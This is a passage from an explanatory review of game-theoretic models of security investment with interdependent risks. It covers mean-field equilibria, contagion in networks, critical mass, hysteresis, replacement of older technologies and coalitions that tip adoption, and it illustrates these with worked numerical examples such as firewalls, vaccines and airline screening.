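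The distribution of security levels, meaning the share of players at each level, now takes the place of the single average. The two steps remain the same. We first assume a distribution and find the spending plan that is best for a player if that distribution never changes. We then work out what distribution results in the long run if everyone follows that plan. In equilibrium, the two distributions match. The distribution then stays constant even though individual players' security levels still rise and fall.

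Adlakha and Johari prove that at least one such equilibrium exists when the players' choices are strategic complements. Players who assume that others are more secure then aim for higher security themselves, which makes the resulting population more secure. If the calculation starts from the most pessimistic assumption, each recalculation can therefore only move the distribution upwards, until it settles at the smallest equilibrium. If it starts from the most optimistic assumption, the distribution moves downwards to the largest equilibrium. These are the smallest and largest only among equilibria in which more secure players aim at least as high as less secure ones. In the example at a price of 80, the smallest equilibrium is no adoption and the largest is full adoption.

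The numerical experiment uses security levels from 0 to 50. In each period, a player at level 20 has a 50% chance of avoiding a direct loss, and a player at level 50 has a 71% chance. A player's level also drifts up or down by one step at random. The runs start with every player at the lowest level, so they reach the smallest equilibrium, which matters most for a population that begins without protection.

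The population ends up less secure when each unit of security costs more. Decay also has a strong effect. Adlakha and Johari first gave each player's security level a 40% chance of drifting up and a 40% chance of drifting down. When they changed the chances to 45% down and 35% up, and then to 50% down and 30% up, the population quickly bunched at low levels. They conclude that a network administrator should try to stop protection from going out of date, for instance by keeping antivirus software updated.

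The most interesting test varies how much players interact. Some players have an interaction parameter of 0.9, so other players' failures affect them almost in full, and others have a parameter of 0.1. When all players are at 0.9, the average security level is very low. Replacing even a small fraction of them with players at 0.1 raises the average for everyone, including the players still at 0.9.

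This happens because players that interact less benefit more from their own investment. If everyone else is certain to fail, a player with high interaction gains only 0.1 percentage points of safety for each point by which it reduces its direct risk, because contamination will probably cause a loss anyway. A player with low interaction gains 0.9 points, so it invests even in a hostile environment, which makes the environment less hostile for the others. Adlakha and Johari infer that limiting interaction slightly can improve the security of a whole network. They show this for only one set of invented numbers and leave out what people lose by interacting less. But they identify high interaction as a cause of poor security that is separate from the price or quality of protection.

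### Losses that spread through a network

In the example, a contaminated agent does not contaminate anyone else. But computer worms spread from victim to victim along particular connections, rather than striking the population at random. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (Lelarge and Bolot, 2008) combines a model of an epidemic with a model of the decision to invest.

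Lelarge and Bolot connect each pair of agents at random, so that an agent has λ neighbours on average, a small number compared with the population. An infected agent infects each unprotected neighbour independently with a certain probability. An agent's risk of infection therefore depends on its neighbours' risk, which depends in turn on its own. Lelarge and Bolot avoid this circularity by calculating the probability that a neighbour becomes infected through its other connections only. In a large, sparse random network, there are almost no loops around an agent, so these other connections lead away from it like the branches of a tree. The infections that reach the agent through different neighbours are then independent.

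Call the probability that a neighbour becomes infected in this way h, and let r be the chance that an infected neighbour passes the infection on. If protection is partial and removes all of the direct risk, then

h = 1 − [1 − p(1 − x)] · e^(−λrh).

The bracket is the average chance of escaping a direct loss, and the last factor is the chance that no neighbour passes on the infection. The threshold cost is pL · e^(−λrh), because protection pays off only if no neighbour would have passed on the infection anyway. A full solution therefore contains two fixed points. The infection rate must be consistent with itself for any given adoption share, and the adoption share must be consistent with the choices that follow from the infection rate.

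Lelarge and Bolot call this a *local* mean field because it keeps track of the connections around each agent. They expect it to be exact for sparse random networks as the number of agents grows without limit. Their companion paper, *Network externalities and the deployment of security features and protocols* (2008), contains a proof for one case.

They find that if protection does not reduce contagion, there is a range of prices at which either everyone invests or no one does. Chains of infection can make this range very wide. With ten neighbours on average, r = 0.5, a direct risk of p = 0.01 and a loss of 1,000, about 99% of an unprotected population becomes infected. Protection is then worth only 0.07 to a sole investor, but it would be worth 10 if everyone else had it.

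But the equilibrium with full adoption is extremely fragile in this case. By the same formulas, if 1% of agents lacked protection, one agent in 10,000 would suffer a direct loss, and in a very large network this would still be enough to infect nearly everybody. Protection would again be worth about 0.07. The critical mass is in effect the whole population, so the better equilibrium exists in the model but could hardly survive in practice. Partial protection can have an attainable critical mass only if contagion is weak enough that a few failures die out.

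Complete protection works much better in the same network. There is always a single equilibrium, and about 73% of agents buy protection even if it costs 500, which is half of the loss. The remaining 27% rely on the others and face a 50% risk of a loss, which makes them indifferent between paying and not paying.

### Who invests when some agents have more connections

Lelarge and Bolot let the number of neighbours vary, but their agents decide without considering how many they have. *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (Leduc and Momot, 2015) assumes that each agent knows how many neighbours it has but not who those neighbours are connected to. For instance, a person may know how many people she emails but not how many people each of them emails.

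Each agent assumes that its neighbours fail independently with the same probability. In equilibrium, this probability must equal the average failure probability that results from agents' choices. The average weights each agent by its number of connections, because well-connected agents appear in more neighbourhoods. If half of the population has one connection and the other half has nine, a randomly chosen neighbour has nine connections 90% of the time.

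Suppose p = 0.1, L = 1,000 and each connection has a 5% chance of transmitting a loss. The table shows the resulting threshold costs for two agents.

| | Agent with 2 connections | Agent with 20 connections |
|---|---|---|
| **Contamination risk** | 10% | 64% |
| **Threshold cost, partial protection** | 90 | 36 |
| **Threshold cost, complete protection** | 188 | 677 |

Leduc and Momot prove that this contrast is general. Under partial protection (their "self protection"), only agents with fewer connections than some cut-off invest. Well-connected agents gain little from removing their direct risk, because they will probably suffer a loss from a neighbour anyway. Under complete protection (their "total protection"), only agents with more connections than some cut-off invest, because they have the most contamination to avoid.

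Well-connected agents also spread the most damage, so complete protection attracts the buyers whose purchases help others most, while partial protection attracts those whose purchases help least. Leduc and Momot's example is two-factor authentication, which requires a code from the user's phone as well as a password. It makes an email account harder to break into directly, but does not stop the user from opening an infected attachment from a friend. By their reasoning, people with many contacts have the least incentive to switch it on. That follows only if an infected attachment does the same damage as a stolen password, so that suffering both is no worse than suffering one.

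They also study protection that stops contamination but not direct losses. Condoms, for example, protect against HIV from a sexual partner but not from a contaminated syringe in a hospital. Here too the well-connected agents invest, and there is only one equilibrium. The equilibrium can therefore be unique without complete protection, as long as the protection covers the risk from others.

If a loss becomes more likely to pass along each connection, fewer agents buy the technology when it protects them partially, and more buy it when it protects them completely. Under partial protection, investment also falls when agents have more connections. This agrees with what Adlakha and Johari found in a few simulations that varied interaction, but here it is a theorem.

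Leduc and Momot then let the price depend on total demand, as it might if vaccine were scarce or if a new scanner became cheaper to make in large numbers. The cut-offs still apply. Under complete protection, however, they can guarantee a single equilibrium only if the price rises with demand. If mass production lowers the price, each purchase makes the next one cheaper, which may create several equilibria even when the risk alone would not.

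La also sorts agents by their number of connections, using a *population game*, a model of a few large groups in which only the share of each group taking each action matters. An agent may buy protection, buy insurance or do nothing. Protection lowers the expected damage of every attack, whether it comes directly from outside or through a neighbour. The damage from several attacks adds up, so protection is always worth more when there are more attacks.

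In one of his numerical examples, an attack costs an unprotected agent 100 and a protected agent 10, and protection costs 300. Protection saves 90 per attack, so it is better than doing nothing if an agent expects more than about 3.3 attacks. But insurance costs 40 and repays 80% of losses above 20, up to a limit of 500. Protection is better than insurance only if an agent expects more than about 8.4 attacks, by which point the insurance payout has reached its limit. If a direct attack has a probability of 0.95, as in the example, and each neighbour brings half as many attacks as come directly from outside, agents with 16 or more connections buy protection and the others buy insurance.

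In La's game, as in Leduc and Momot's complete-protection case, the well-connected agents invest. The game can have several equilibria, but the same number of agents in each group buy protection in all of them, so the population cannot settle at a low level of protection when a higher one is also an equilibrium. The equilibria differ only in who buys insurance, which moves the cost of a loss to the insurer without making anyone else safer.

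When La increased the average number of connections, a larger share of agents usually bought protection, but a single infection also became more likely to spread through a large part of the network. He suspects that the extra protection encouraged some fairly well-connected agents not to buy it themselves. The adoption share alone is therefore an unreliable measure of security, because it also matters which agents adopt.

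### When the average is a good guide

Real populations are finite, so a mean-field equilibrium is only an approximation. Adlakha and Johari give conditions under which the approximation is good. If everyone else follows the mean-field strategy, what one player could gain by tracking all the others exactly shrinks to zero as the number of players grows. Their conditions require that payoffs have a limit and that a small change in the population, or in the player's own action, has only a small effect on the player's payoffs and future security.

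In the example, the mean-field approximation quickly becomes accurate as the number of agents grows. The mean-field value of protection to a sole investor is 50, while the exact value is 31 with two agents, 48.6 with ten and 49.9 with a hundred.

The effect of chance shrinks slowly as the population grows. If each agent invested independently with a probability of 68%, the actual share would typically differ from 68% by about 7 percentage points with 50 agents and 1.5 points with 1,000. When Adlakha and Johari simulated their game with 50 players, the errors were large and accumulated over time, but with 1,000 players the result was very close to the mean-field one. A few dozen airlines or electricity companies may therefore be too few for the mean-field result to be accurate, particularly if the adoption share is near the critical mass, where a small random difference can determine the outcome.

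The requirement that small changes have small effects can also fail. In the network where nearly everyone could become infected if 1% of agents lacked protection, protection is worth 10 at full adoption and 0.07 just below it. At such a point, the average is unreliable however large the population is.

#### Large agents

One premise of a population game, according to La, is that one agent's choice has very little effect on the others. This premise does not hold for a cloud provider or a major airline. Suppose that in the example one company owns 20% of the computers, and nobody else has protection. If the company protects none of its machines, it expects to lose 550 per machine. If it protects all of them at a price of 80 each, its expected cost per machine falls to about 506, because its machines no longer contaminate one another. A small owner in the same position would not invest. If any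 company owned more than about 8% of the machines, it would protect all of its own at this price, and "nobody invests" would no longer be an equilibrium.

A mean-field model can include a large party by treating it separately. *A Principal-Agent Mean-Field Game Model of Insurance with Risk Interdependence* (2026) does this for an insurer that sells contracts to a large population facing cyber risk. The customers respond to any given contract by reaching a mean-field equilibrium, and the insurer chooses its contract anticipating this response. An equilibrium among the customers always exists in this model, but it is unique only under additional conditions.

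#### Clusters

A population average also hides groups that deal mainly with one another. In the example, a group that made up a tenth of the population could not sustain adoption on its own if its members mixed evenly with everyone else, because protection would be worth only 54 to each of them. But if at least 68% of their contacts were within the group, protection would be worth 80 or more to each member as long as the others kept it. The group could then stay protected indefinitely even if nobody outside it invested.

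Network models do not automatically solve this problem. Lelarge and Bolot, Leduc and Momot, and La all assume, in effect, that an agent's neighbours are not connected to one another. La notes that many real networks have much more local clustering, and that his findings may not apply directly to them. Leduc and Momot expect their cut-offs to hold at least approximately in denser networks, as long as agents with more connections still face more contamination. They are more cautious about airports, one of their main examples, because an airport can see the whole route network and need not rely on its own number of connections.

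#### Failures with a common cause

Averaging works because variations from independent failures cancel out. If many systems share a flaw, they may all fail on the same day, and a larger population does not average this out.

Common causes also change the incentive to invest, even if every agent's average risk stays the same. Protection removes only the direct risk, so it helps an agent only when the agent would have had a direct loss and no contamination. In the example with no adoption, the probability of a direct loss is 10% and the probability of contamination is 50%. If the two are independent, protection prevents a loss 5% of the time and is worth 50. If the same events cause both, so that every direct loss coincides with contamination, protection never prevents a loss and is worth nothing. If the two never coincide, it is worth 100. An agent who knows only the average risks therefore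 cannot tell what protection is worth.

Newer mean-field models can include both groups and shared shocks. *Linear-Quadratic Graphon Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (2024) arranges users in clusters, such as firms, and adds a random disturbance that affects all users. It uses a *graphon*, a function that describes how strongly the parts of a very large network are connected. In its network-security example, the resulting strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium of the finite game. But the example uses invented parameters and lets users adjust their spending continuously, so it does not show how a shared flaw would affect an all-or-nothing choice like the one at a price of 80.

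## When a better technology ends the status quo

A new technology ends the status quo if somebody gains by adopting it while nobody else has it. In the example with identical agents and partial protection, this requires a price below 50, even though protection would be worth 100 to each agent once they all had it. *Network externalities and the deployment of security features and protocols*, by Lelarge and Bolot, describes the same gap in internet security, where early adopters may gain far less than they pay.

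A technology can be more efficient because it costs less, protects its owner better or protects other people better. Each improvement moves the equilibrium differently, and some can reduce adoption.

### A lower price

Suppose nobody has invested and the price of partial protection falls in steps from 80.

| Price | Value to a sole buyer | Critical mass | What an unprotected population does |
|---|---|---|---|
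| 80 | 50 | 68% | Nobody invests |
| 60 | 50 | 26% | Nobody invests |
| 51 | 50 | 3% | Nobody invests |
| 45 | 50 | None needed | Everyone invests |

The cuts from 80 to 51 sell nothing, though they make the status quo much easier to disturb.

At a price of 45, the first buyer gains 5. Its purchase makes everyone else slightly safer from contamination, so the next buyer gains slightly more, and the last gains 55. Adoption doesn't stop partway because the threshold cost keeps rising, from 50 to 100, as adoption spreads. A small price cut, from 51 to 49, therefore takes the population from no adoption to full adoption.

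Lelarge examines how adoption changes as the price falls, when agents face different losses. If there is a critical mass, the equilibrium with adoption first appears with a substantial share of agents adopting, because adoption by a smaller group could not be an equilibrium at that price. No adoption also remains an equilibrium until the price falls below what the first buyer would pay.

The table assumes that a population stays where it is as long as nobody gains by moving alone. Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman (2026) call this rule *status-quo inertia* in *Changing the Game*. They conclude that adding a better option may change nothing, because the old equilibrium can remain an equilibrium. This conclusion follows almost immediately from the rule, so it does not show that real populations behave this way.

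Dong and Wu (2026), in *Building a Sovereign Benchmark The Limits of Private Coordination*, study financial institutions deciding whether to organise their trading around a particular government bond, which is more useful when others do the same. Once the bond's quality passes a threshold, widespread use can sustain itself, but it is still an equilibrium for no institution to use the bond. Dong and Wu then let institutions sometimes choose the less profitable option. If such choices are rare and the population is large, adoption stays high most of the time only if quality passes a second, higher threshold.

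In the example, their method puts the second boundary at a price of about 72, the average of the threshold cost over all adoption shares. Between 72 and 100, full adoption can persist once it exists, but a population that makes occasional mistakes would eventually spend most of its time unprotected. Between 50 and 72, the same population would eventually spend most of its time protected, although a large population could take extremely long to get there.

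A sole user of Dong and Wu's bond gains nothing, so improving the bond's quality cannot attract a first user, although better quality sometimes can when a technology offers partial protection.

### Why a later price rise need not reverse the change

Suppose the price falls to 45, everyone invests, and the seller then raises the price back to 80. Everyone keeps paying, because protection is worth 100 to each agent while all the others have it. Full adoption therefore continues at any price up to 100. Above 100, everyone drops out, and the price then has to fall below 50 to bring them back.

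At any price between 50 and 100, the population may therefore be protected or unprotected, depending on what happened earlier. This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*. Because of it, the benefits of a temporary price cut may outlast the cut, but a temporary price rise can also do lasting damage.

*Social imitation dynamics of vaccination driven by vaccine effectiveness and beliefs* reports hysteresis in simulations where people tend to copy others who have done better. Vaccination collapsed abruptly when its cost rose too high or its effectiveness fell too low. It recovered only at a lower cost or a higher effectiveness than at the point of collapse. The simulated people did not calculate best responses, so hysteresis does not seem to require agents who do.

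When India's demonetisation made cash scarce for a time, people's use of digital wallets rose, and it stayed higher after the shortage ended. Crouzet and colleagues, cited in *Technology Adoption and Network Externalities in Financial Systems* (Kikuchi, 2026), attribute 45% of the response to complementarities, meaning that each person's adoption made the wallets more useful to others. The rest must have had other causes, so lasting adoption after a temporary shock does not by itself prove that there are two equilibria.

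How firmly a population is stuck with the status quo also depends on how strongly its members affect one another. In a simulation in *Competing Technologies* (2010), one technology had captured two-thirds of a market with more than 2,000 adopters. When the researchers halved the benefit that this technology's users gained from one another, the market immediately began to lock in to the rival technology.

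In the security example, the counterpart is a fall in contamination. Suppose agents reorganised their networks so that, with nobody protected, each had a 71% chance of escaping contamination instead of 50%. Protection would then be worth 71 to a sole buyer. The status quo would end at a price of 60, at which nobody bought protection before, even though the product had not changed.

### Better protection for the owner

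Unlike a price cut, a better product raises the value of protection. Suppose an early product stops only half of direct losses. It is worth 25 to a sole buyer and about 35 to each agent if everyone has it. A product that stops all direct losses is worth 50 to a sole buyer and 100 to each agent if everyone has it. The improvement doubles the value to a sole buyer but nearly triples the value under full adoption, because agents also suffer less contamination when everyone has the better product.

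A better product can therefore make full adoption an equilibrium without eliminating the one in which nobody adopts. At a price of 60, full adoption becomes possible once the product stops about 73% of direct losses. But even a product that stops all direct losses is worth only 50 to a sole buyer, so improving that protection alone could not start adoption at that price. The seller would have to cut the price or make the product stop some contamination as well.

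Adlakha and Johari prove a general version of this in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*. If investments are complements and a better technology makes higher security more rewarding, neither the smallest nor the largest equilibrium can become less secure. The smallest may stay unchanged, as it does when the price in the example falls from 80 to 60. In their simulation, where owners can adjust security by degrees, even small changes in cost noticeably changed the population's security levels. The jump in the example is sudden partly because every agent is identical and every choice is all-or-nothing.

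#### Replacing an older technology

Most new security products enter a population that already has some protection. Suppose everyone already uses technology A, which costs 20 a year and stops half of direct losses. Technology B stops all of them. Let v be the average share of the direct risk that remains, which is 1 with no protection, 0.5 if everyone uses A and 0 if everyone uses B. An agent's chance of escaping contamination is 2^−v, which matches the earlier formula when B is the only technology available.

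A did not need a critical mass because it was worth 25 to its first buyer and cost 20. Once everyone has it, B must offer enough extra protection to justify its extra price.

| | Everyone else uses A | Everyone else uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of escaping contamination** | 71% | 100% |
| **Value of A, compared with no protection** | 35 | 50 |
| **Value of B, compared with no protection** | 71 | 100 |
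| **Most that an agent would pay for B over A** | 35 | 50 |
| **Highest acceptable price for B** | 55 | 70 |

If B costs 60, the extra price is 40. An agent surrounded by users of A gains only 35 by switching, less than the extra price, so the population stays with A. An agent surrounded by users of B gains 50, so a population that already had B would keep it. The critical mass is about 36%. If B costs 50, the extra price is only 30 and everyone switches to B.

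The older technology, A, both hurts and helps B's chances. A has already removed half the direct risk, which leaves less for B to remove. But A has also reduced contamination, which makes protection against direct risk more valuable, and an agent that switches to B no longer pays for A. In this example, B can sell for up to 55 to users of A, compared with 50 to agents with neither technology.

Lowering the price of A would make B harder to sell. If B costs 50, A's seller can keep the whole population by cutting its price from 20 to 14, which raises the extra price of B to 36. Each agent's expected yearly cost, including losses, would be about 342 with A and 50 with B. A's seller can keep its customers despite this difference because an agent that switches alone does not get most of the saving.

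### Better protection for everyone else

An airline with a new scanner might scan only the bags it loads onto its own planes, or it might also scan the bags it hands to other carriers. Under partial protection, scanning the bags it hands over adds nothing to the scanner's value for the first buyer, because it protects only other airlines.

An improvement in how well the technology protects others can still make adoption easier to sustain. In the example, suppose each buyer blocks half of the threats it would otherwise pass on. Protection is then worth 50 to a sole buyer and 71 if everyone has it, and at a price of 60 the critical mass is about 53%. If each buyer blocks all of those threats, the value under full adoption rises to 100 and the critical mass falls to 26%. Protection is still worth only 50 to a sole buyer, so such an improvement cannot attract a first buyer.

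With complete protection, cutting the price from 300 to 200 raises adoption from about 64% to 83%. Adoption stops there because contamination is then so low that another buyer would gain less than 200. If the price returns to 300, adoption returns to 64%. There is no jump or hysteresis, and a seller would see some response to every price cut.

Now suppose the price stays at 300 and the technology gets better at protecting others. A protected agent is itself completely safe, but at first it blocks only 80% of the threats it would otherwise pass on. At that level, about 80% of agents invest. If an upgrade raises the share of threats blocked to 100%, adoption falls to about 64%.

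The upgrade makes agents without protection safer, so some buyers give up protection until the remaining risk is again just large enough to justify paying 300 for it. Both before and after the upgrade, buyers block about 64% of the threats that agents would pass on if nobody had protection.

The upgrade also leaves every agent's expected cost at 300. Buyers pay 300, and the others expect to lose 300. But average spending on protection falls from about 239 to 191 per agent, while average losses rise from about 61 to 109.

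#### The firewall model

In *An Analytical Approach to the Adoption of Asymmetric Bidirectional Firewalls*, Khouzani, Sen and Shroff (2012) found this effect in a model of internet service providers. Each provider can install a firewall that checks traffic in both directions, which protects its own customers from incoming attacks and other providers' customers from outgoing ones. The model assumes that an intrusion does not spread beyond its first victim.

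Providers reconsider at random times whether to use a firewall. Each compares its expected costs with and without one, assuming that the current share of adopters will last. Every new firewall helps all providers, but Khouzani and colleagues prove that providers without a firewall benefit more. Investments are therefore substitutes, and the model has no critical mass.

They also prove that better blocking of outgoing attacks lowers adoption while leaving every provider's expected total cost unchanged. As in the example, the risk depends on the adoption share multiplied by the share of outgoing attacks each firewall blocks. When firewalls block a larger share, adoption falls until the product is the same as before.

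Firewall makers have a reason to leave out protection for others, because adding it would reduce their sales even if it cost nothing. When providers decide for themselves whether to buy a firewall, damage from intrusions is also lowest if firewalls block no outgoing attacks, because more providers then buy them. If a planner could choose adoption directly, however, the best firewall would block as many outgoing attacks as possible.

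These results do not cover firewalls that cooperate, a case Khouzani and colleagues exclude. Such firewalls might, for instance, share information so that two of them stop more attacks than they would independently. Cooperation could make a firewall more valuable to its owner as others install them, which might restore a critical mass.

A purchase fee also makes adoption in the model depend on who already owns a firewall. A provider without one considers both the fee and the running cost, while an owner considers only the running cost. Suppose the example's yearly price of 300 consists of a purchase fee of 100 and a running cost of 200. New buyers then stop at an adoption share of 64%, but existing owners keep using their firewalls up to 83%. If the seller gave free copies to 75% of agents, all of those agents would keep using them. Hysteresis can therefore occur without complementarity,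 though here it comes from money already spent and produces no sudden jump.

Short-sighted providers may install more firewalls than patient ones. This happens if the purchase fee is small compared with the running cost and an intrusion does most of its harm at once. Short-sighted providers give little weight to the future, so the harm of an intrusion then matters more to them than the continuing cost of preventing it.

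#### When one improvement helps both the owner and others

Many upgrades protect both their owners and others, since a computer that is harder to infect is also less likely to infect its neighbours. Lelarge and Bolot modelled infection through a network and found that better technology can reduce adoption at a given price. Stronger protection makes infection rare with fewer adopters, so some agents can go without it and rely on the others.

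Their formulas also show that the result depends on where the population starts. In the network described earlier, where agents have ten neighbours on average, suppose protection costs 400 and removes all the direct risk.

| Chance that an infected neighbour infects a protected agent | Value to a sole buyer | Adoption if nobody starts with protection | Adoption if nearly everyone starts with it |
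|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 364 | 0% | 97% |
| 0% | 993 | 75% | 75% |

With the weaker technology, an unprotected population stays unprotected because about 25% of agents must invest before the rest will follow. The better technology removes this barrier and raises adoption from zero to 75%. In a population that had already adopted the weaker technology, the same improvement lowers adoption from 97% to 75%. The share of agents who become infected still falls from about 15% to 10%, so a drop in adoption after an upgrade does not necessarily mean that the upgrade made people less safe.

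Vaccines can show a similar pattern. Wu, Fu and Wang (2011), in *Imperfect Vaccine Aggravates the Long-Standing Dilemma of Voluntary Vaccination*, found that uptake first rises with a vaccine's effectiveness and later falls. If the disease is infectious enough, everyone chooses a moderately effective vaccine, but some people decline a better one. The number of people the vaccine protects rises throughout.

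### Why real thresholds are less sharp

#### Different losses

Agents with different losses don't all switch at the same price, as identical agents would. The next table shows where a population that starts unprotected ends up under partial protection. The average loss is 1,000 in every column.

| Price | Every agent would lose 1,000 | Half would lose 500 and half 1,500 | Losses spread evenly from 0 to 2,000 |
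|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| 60 | 0% | 50% | 61% |
| 45 | 100% | 50% | 73% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 83% |

With two groups, adoption rises in two smaller jumps instead of one large one. The agents with more to lose buy when the price falls below 75, and the others wait until it falls below about 35. *Adoption of bundled services with network externalities and correlated affinities* (2013) contains a similar result for services that become more useful as more people join. When half the users value the service for itself and half do not, adoption can settle at none, half or all of the users.

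The wide spread in the last column removes the jump, but a modest spread does not. If losses were spread evenly from 800 to 1,200, the status quo would end at a price of 60 instead of 50, and full adoption would survive only up to 80 instead of 100. Lelarge shows that a critical mass is more likely when many agents have losses close to the largest, because many people are then still willing to pay a high price after the first few have bought. Differences in the cost of installing protection should have much the same effect, since agents with low costs will also buy early.

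#### Doubts about the product and about other people

Agents may not know whether a new product works. If they think it has an 80% chance of working and otherwise does nothing, it is worth 40 to a sole buyer instead of 50. Nobody then buys it at a price of 45, which would have ended the status quo if agents had been sure the product worked.

They may also doubt that anyone else will buy. Avramopoulos (2012), in *Architectural innovation*, argues that better internet technologies often fail for this reason. An investment in them is wasted if too few others follow, so people who dislike risk don't invest even when they would gain on average.

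Dislike of risk can make partial protection less valuable to an agent who buys it alone, because it removes little of that agent's risk. Suppose each agent would pay 620 to avoid an even chance of losing 1,000 and is equally cautious at every level of wealth. By Lelarge and Bolot's formula for agents who dislike risk, protection is then worth about 45 to a sole buyer, compared with 50 for a risk-neutral one. If everyone has protection, it is worth about 159 to each agent, compared with 100 if they were risk-neutral.

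A sole buyer lowers its chance of a loss only from 55% to 50%, and may pay for protection and still suffer the loss. A buyer in a protected population lowers its chance from 10% to zero. Caution therefore discourages the first purchase and makes full adoption more durable, which widens the range of prices at which a population can get stuck.

#### Switching costs

*The Web economy* (2011) points out that the time and training needed to move to a new system can keep people with an old product even when nobody else's choice matters to them. It also lists termination penalties, money already spent and incompatibility with other things the customer owns.

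If switching costs the equivalent of 10 a year, the price in the single-technology example must fall below 40 instead of 50 to end the status quo. If switching back costs the same, full adoption persists at prices up to 110 instead of 100. Eshaghi Gordji, Berahman and Eshaghi (2026), in *Strategic Inertia and Institutional Change*, derive a similar relation for two players who do not always choose the better option. They calculate the tax on the old option that would make each player equally likely to keep it or leave it, and this tax rises one for one with the switching cost.

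Money already spent can matter even more. In the example with two technologies, an agent that switches to B saves the 20 a year it was paying for A, so it will pay up to 55 for B. If it has bought A outright, it saves nothing by switching and will pay at most 35. At a price of 50, agents would therefore replace A with B if they rent A, but not if they own it. They may not adopt a new technology until the old one wears out.

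#### Compatibility with the old technology

Some security technologies, such as a new way of encrypting messages, work only between parties that both have them. A sole adopter gains nothing, so the status quo persists at any positive price. *On incremental deployability* (2018) argues that internet technologies in general need a critical mass of users to spread, because each user's benefit grows with the number of users.

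Network engineers call a technology *incrementally deployable* if it benefits each adopter even when no one else adopts it. In the security game, this means that its value to a sole buyer exceeds its price. Avramopoulos warns that such a technology may still fail to spread. His example is TCP, the internet protocol that makes computers slow down when the network is crowded. A sender who ignored this rule could take more than a fair share of the capacity, yet more aggressive protocols have not displaced TCP. He suggests that senders cooperate because if one stopped, others would stop too. An equilibrium can thus persist even when a lone user would gain in the short run by switching, provided that others would notice and respond.

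A user can avoid incompatibility by running the old and new technologies together, but then has to pay for both. An agent that must keep A while adopting B will pay at most 35 for B, just as if it had bought A outright. *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (2026) includes such dual users alongside people who use only one technology, and assumes that people adopt the alternative only after enough recent contact with it. The paper draws on work by Adner and Kapoor, who describe cases where a new technology makes early progress while the old one stays viable, so both hold a substantial market share for a long time.

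## How a population moves from one equilibrium to another

A population can stay at an equilibrium, but the definition does not explain how it gets there. At a price of 60 in the example, no adoption and full adoption are both equilibria. Whether an unprotected population reaches full adoption depends on how its members respond to one another. They may react to the adoption they see, follow a large agent, act on what they expect others to do, or experiment. The price at which the population leaves the status quo differs in each case.

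### Agents who react to what they see

Adlakha and Johari study the simplest response, which they call *myopic learning*, in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*. In each period, every player observes how secure the others are and assumes that this will never change. The player works out the best spending plan on that assumption and follows it for one period before observing again. The assumption is false while the population is still changing, but Adlakha and Johari find it plausible that players in large systems would make it, because predicting how everyone else will learn would take far more information than a player is likely to have.

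If investments are complements and every player starts at the lowest security level, the population becomes steadily more secure, as it does in the calculation that starts from the most pessimistic assumption, and stops at the smallest equilibrium even if better ones exist. If every player starts at the highest level, security falls to the largest equilibrium. Adlakha and Johari suggest that the low starting point could represent the status quo when a more efficient security technology arrives.

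In the example, myopic agents leave the status quo only if the price is below 50. Below that threshold, the price does not affect the pace of adoption, which depends only on how often agents reconsider. If a tenth of the unprotected agents reconsider each year, 65% of the population has protection after ten years, whether the price is 45 or 49.

Much protection is invisible from outside, so agents cannot always tell how many others have it. At a price of 45, they can decide to buy without knowing this, because protection is worth at least 50 whatever the others do. At a price of 60, buying is worthwhile only if more than 26% of the population has already bought, so the decision depends on information they may not have.

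The steady progress also depends on complementarity. Under complete protection, the value of protection instead falls as more agents adopt it, from 550 when nobody has it to 100 when everybody does. At a price of 300, if all agents reacted at the same moment, they would all buy protection, then all give it up, and repeat this forever. Adoption settles at 64% only if they react a few at a time.

#### The rule of status-quo inertia

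In *Changing the Game*, Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues assume status-quo inertia instead of modelling a learning process. A *selection rule* picks the equilibrium that the population plays after a new technology or policy changes the game. Status-quo inertia requires this rule to pick the old equilibrium whenever it is still an equilibrium. The condition represents habits, switching costs, past investments and other obstacles that the model does not describe.

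Myopic learning and the rule give the same prediction for an unprotected population, because agents who see nobody investing at a price of 60 have no reason to start. Their predictions differ for unstable equilibria. At a price of 80, a population at 68% adoption would stay there indefinitely under the rule, whereas myopic agents would leave that state after the smallest disturbance.

The effect of an intervention depends on whether the old equilibrium survives it, and a price change can eliminate that equilibrium just as removing the old option can. Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues conclude that removing or replacing the old option is often more effective than changing prices or adding a new option. But in one of their examples, each of two players earns 3 if both use the old technology and would earn 1 by switching alone, so a subsidy of more than 2 for switching would end the status quo even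 if the old technology remained available. They also discuss Zelle, an American payment service that gained users while older payment methods remained available. They attribute its growth to its place inside banking apps that people already used.

Removing the old option can also leave agents unprotected. Suppose everyone uses technology A, which stops half of direct losses, and declines technology B at a price of 60. If A's seller switched off every copy at once, B would be worth only 50 to a sole buyer, so myopic agents would buy nothing. If copies of A expired one at a time, the first agent to lose A would still be surrounded by users of A, and B would be worth 71 to it. That agent would buy B, and so would each agent whose copy expired later. *Changing the Game* assumes that only one equilibrium remains once the old option has gone, so its result does not cover the sudden withdrawal.

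### When a few agents move first

Myopic agents keep to the status quo until others make it less attractive. Kunreuther and Heal call a group of agents a *critical coalition* if everyone outside it gains by investing once all its members have invested. A *minimum critical coalition* is the smallest such group.

Their example has three airlines, each of which would lose 1,000 if a bomb destroyed its plane. Airlines 1 and 2 each have a direct risk of 10% and expose each of the other airlines to a 10% risk. Airline 3 has a direct risk of 20% and exposes each of the others to a 30% risk.

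| | Cost of screening | Threshold if no other airline screens | Threshold if only airline 3 screens | Threshold if both others screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Airline 1** | 85 | 63 | 90 | 100 |
| **Airline 2** | 85 | 63 | 90 | 100 |
| **Airline 3** | 200 | 162 | – | 200 |

If airline 1 screens alone, its screening saves the plane only when neither of the other airlines has transferred a bomb to it. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, so removing an expected direct loss of 100 is worth only 63, which is less than screening costs. The same is true of airline 2, and airline 3's threshold of 162 is also below its cost, so no airline screens.

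Suppose a regulator or trade association makes airline 3 screen. The thresholds of airlines 1 and 2 rise to at least 90, so both pay 85 to screen. Airline 3 has tipped the industry on its own, which neither of the others could have done because they pose less danger.

Once all three screen, though, airline 3's threshold equals its cost of 200, so it is indifferent between continuing and stopping. If its cost were 201 and it were free to stop, it would. The other airlines' thresholds would then fall to 70, so they would stop too. A coalition that tips a population therefore has a lasting effect only if its members want to keep investing afterwards or have to.

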